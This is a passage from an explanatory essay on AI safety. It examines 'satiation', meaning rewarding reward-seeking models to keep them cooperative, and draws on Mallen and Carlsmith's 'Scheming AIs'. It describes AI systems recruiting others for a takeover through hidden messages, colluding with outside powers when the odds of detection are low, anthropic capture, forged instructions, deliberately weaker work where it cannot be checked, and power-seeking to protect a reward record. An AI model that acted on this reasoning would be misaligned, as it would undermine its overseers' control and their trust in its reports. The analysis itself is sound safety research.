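Some preferences don't suit this kind of experiment. If a model wants its developers to keep its weights permanently, they will either keep them or not, so they can't honestly offer a different outcome in each trial. If it wants its record to stay high for decades, the experiment will end before they can fully deliver that reward.

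### Offers from other people and AIs

A model that is easy to satisfy is also easy for others to bribe. Mallen at Redwood Research describes how a single AI with ambitious goals could recruit many reward-seekers by promising them reward after a takeover. It might send the promise through shared memory or hidden messages. The promise would be fairly believable once a takeover looked possible, because keeping it would take so few resources.

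A patient model might help even without receiving an offer, in the hope that whoever ends up in power, whether a group of people or an AI, will reward it afterwards. Mallen calls this plausible but quite uncertain. He expects it to matter most in high-stakes work, such as monitoring other AIs, where many parties would want to influence the model's decision.

#### What the new power does with the other records

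Suppose a model thinks there is a 30% chance that an outside power will eventually control its record, whatever the model does now. It could quietly help that power. If the developers keep control and catch it, which they would do with probability k, they enter a 0. Otherwise they pay their usual reward h. If the outside power wins, it gives every helper a 1 and leaves the other models with some reward o. Helping then pays when

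0.3(1 − o) > 0.7kh

The table shows how low the chance of detection has to be before helping is worthwhile.

| The model's usual reward | The winner leaves other records alone (o = h) | The winner sets other records to 0 (o = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, without satiation | Below 29% | Below 71% |
| 0.99, with satiation | Below 0.4% | Below 43% |

Satiation works very well against a power that only rewards its helpers, since that power can add just 0.01 to the reward the developers already give. It works much less well against a power that would also erase everyone else's reward, because the reward the developers gave is a number that the power can change if it wins.

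A model that values its score under the original rule gains nothing from the offers in either column. The offers tempt a model that wants recorded reward only if it is willing to wait for reward and its record can still change.

#### Rewards inside a simulation

Simulations could in theory influence impatient models too. Suppose AIs that have already taken over run many simulations of an earlier model at a decisive moment, and reward the simulated model immediately if it helps with a takeover. If there are nine simulated copies for each real one, and a model can't tell which it is, it might conclude that it is 90% likely to be in a simulation. It would then have reason to help in order to get a reward within the current episode. The real copy would reason the same way and help with a real takeover. This kind of influence is known as *anthropic capture*.

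In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith considers the idea highly speculative. It depends on contested views about how to reason about one's own place in the world. It also depends on contested decision theory, since the takeover has already happened by the time anyone runs the simulations. The model would also have to conclude that misaligned AIs, rather than people or something else, are running its simulation. If people kept control, they could run simulations that reward loyalty.

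A model that wants recorded reward is more vulnerable to this argument because the simulators would control the only record it has. A model that values the deserved score could ignore the simulators if its standard is the rule its developers announced. But if its standard is whatever rule really applies to its work, it might decide that the simulators' rule is the one that applies.

#### When a new authority sets the standard

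A model that values the deserved score needs some idea of who may set the standard. Carlsmith considers a model that learns in 2023 to seek a high score by that year's reward process and still uses the 2023 standard in 2024. Such a model would have less reason to interfere with the process, but he thinks training is less likely to produce it, because updates would work against its goal whenever the two years' standards differed.

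That objection doesn't apply to a model that judges each piece of work by the rule in force when it did the work. But the model still has to accept new rules for new work. If it has learned to accept them from whoever runs the training system, it would also accept them from a thief who stole its weights or an AI that had taken over the company.

If a model values the score its work deserved under the rule in force at the time, a new authority could direct what it did next but couldn't reward it for having helped earlier, because its old work would still deserve the same score. If a model instead values its score under the latest rule, a future power could tempt it by promising to adopt a rule that gives full marks to everyone who helped that power. This would tempt the model about as much as a promise to edit the record would tempt a model that values the record.

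Forged instructions are a more immediate danger. Developers want the model to believe what they tell it about scoring, but an intruder who can imitate them would benefit from the same trust.

To make models less responsive to outsiders, Mallen at Redwood Research suggests training several copies in situations that look identical, with reward functions designed by different people. The developers would deploy only the copy trained on their own function. They could also monitor models' reasoning for interest in other people's rewards, or make their own continued control look more certain than it is. Mallen thinks such false beliefs could damage a model's advice on strategy, and would consider them mainly for models used as monitors.

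### Objections to satiation

#### The model may not believe the promise

If a model is only 50% sure that its developers will keep a promise of reward, the inequality for rebellion gives a threshold of about 50%, no matter how large the promised reward is. Mallen at Redwood Research thinks such doubt would be reasonable, because developers control so much of what a model sees that it could suspect them of planting any of its beliefs. Developers may also soon stop depending on the model's trust, which would give them less reason to keep their word.

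A model that wants recorded reward normally never sees its record, so it can't check whether past rewards were entered. Developers could give it access to the record, but they would have to make sure it could read the entries without changing them. A model that wants the deserved score can check a promise more easily by reading the scoring rule, provided it believes the file it sees is the real one.

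#### The model may stop trying

Readers of Mallen's drafts disagreed most about whether a satisfied model would do worse work. Some couldn't see why it would, while others thought it almost certain. In principle, a pure reward-seeker would still work for a bonus of 0.01. But a real model might give up sooner, as with the spillway motivation, because its preference for finishing quickly outweighs such a small bonus.

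Further training might restore the effort, at some risk to safety. Suppose the model would originally lose 50 times as much by being caught as it could gain from a takeover. Training it to work hard for a small bonus could make the bonus matter more to it, until the possible loss no longer outweighed the gain. Mallen compares this to people getting used to good fortune.

Satiation might also improve the work of a mostly helpful model that cheats only for the score, even on tasks its developers can't check. They can measure changes in effort on tasks they can check, and Mallen sees little reason for the results to differ on other tasks, unless the model deliberately does worse where nobody can tell.

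#### More ambitious motives may take over

Mallen considers a model whose motivation is 90% easy to satisfy and 10% ambitious. Satisfying the larger part could leave the ambitious part to determine most of the model's decisions.

How much this matters depends on the chance of getting caught. If only a takeover can achieve the ambitious goal, cooperation is worth 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891 to the model, so it would rebel openly only if it were more than about 89% sure of success. The wish for reward still holds it back, because rebelling puts that reward at risk. But if the model could hide a flaw in its safety research with no risk of detection, it would get the same reward whether or not it did so, and its choice would depend on the 10% weight it gives the ambitious goal. Developers therefore need good evidence about a model's other motives before they satisfy its wish for a score.

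#### Satiation may fail for far more capable systems

Once a model is almost certain that it could take over, even a promised 0.99 is less than it could get by force. Mallen doesn't expect satiation to work indefinitely, and doubts that a vastly superhuman system would stay under its developers' control unless it mostly shared their aims. A weaker model could also overestimate its chances and rebel too early. The lottery in Mallen's procedure wouldn't necessarily reveal this overconfidence, since a model may judge a stated 99% chance more accurately than its own chance of success.

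The target still matters at this level of ability. Controlling later scoring adds nothing to a score deserved under the original rule, but a model that wants recorded reward might care about keeping the number as well as getting it. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes a model that wants to make sure nobody ever edits a number in a database. If that model received a 1 today, it would have a reason to gain power and keep it for as long as the database existed, so that it could protect the number.
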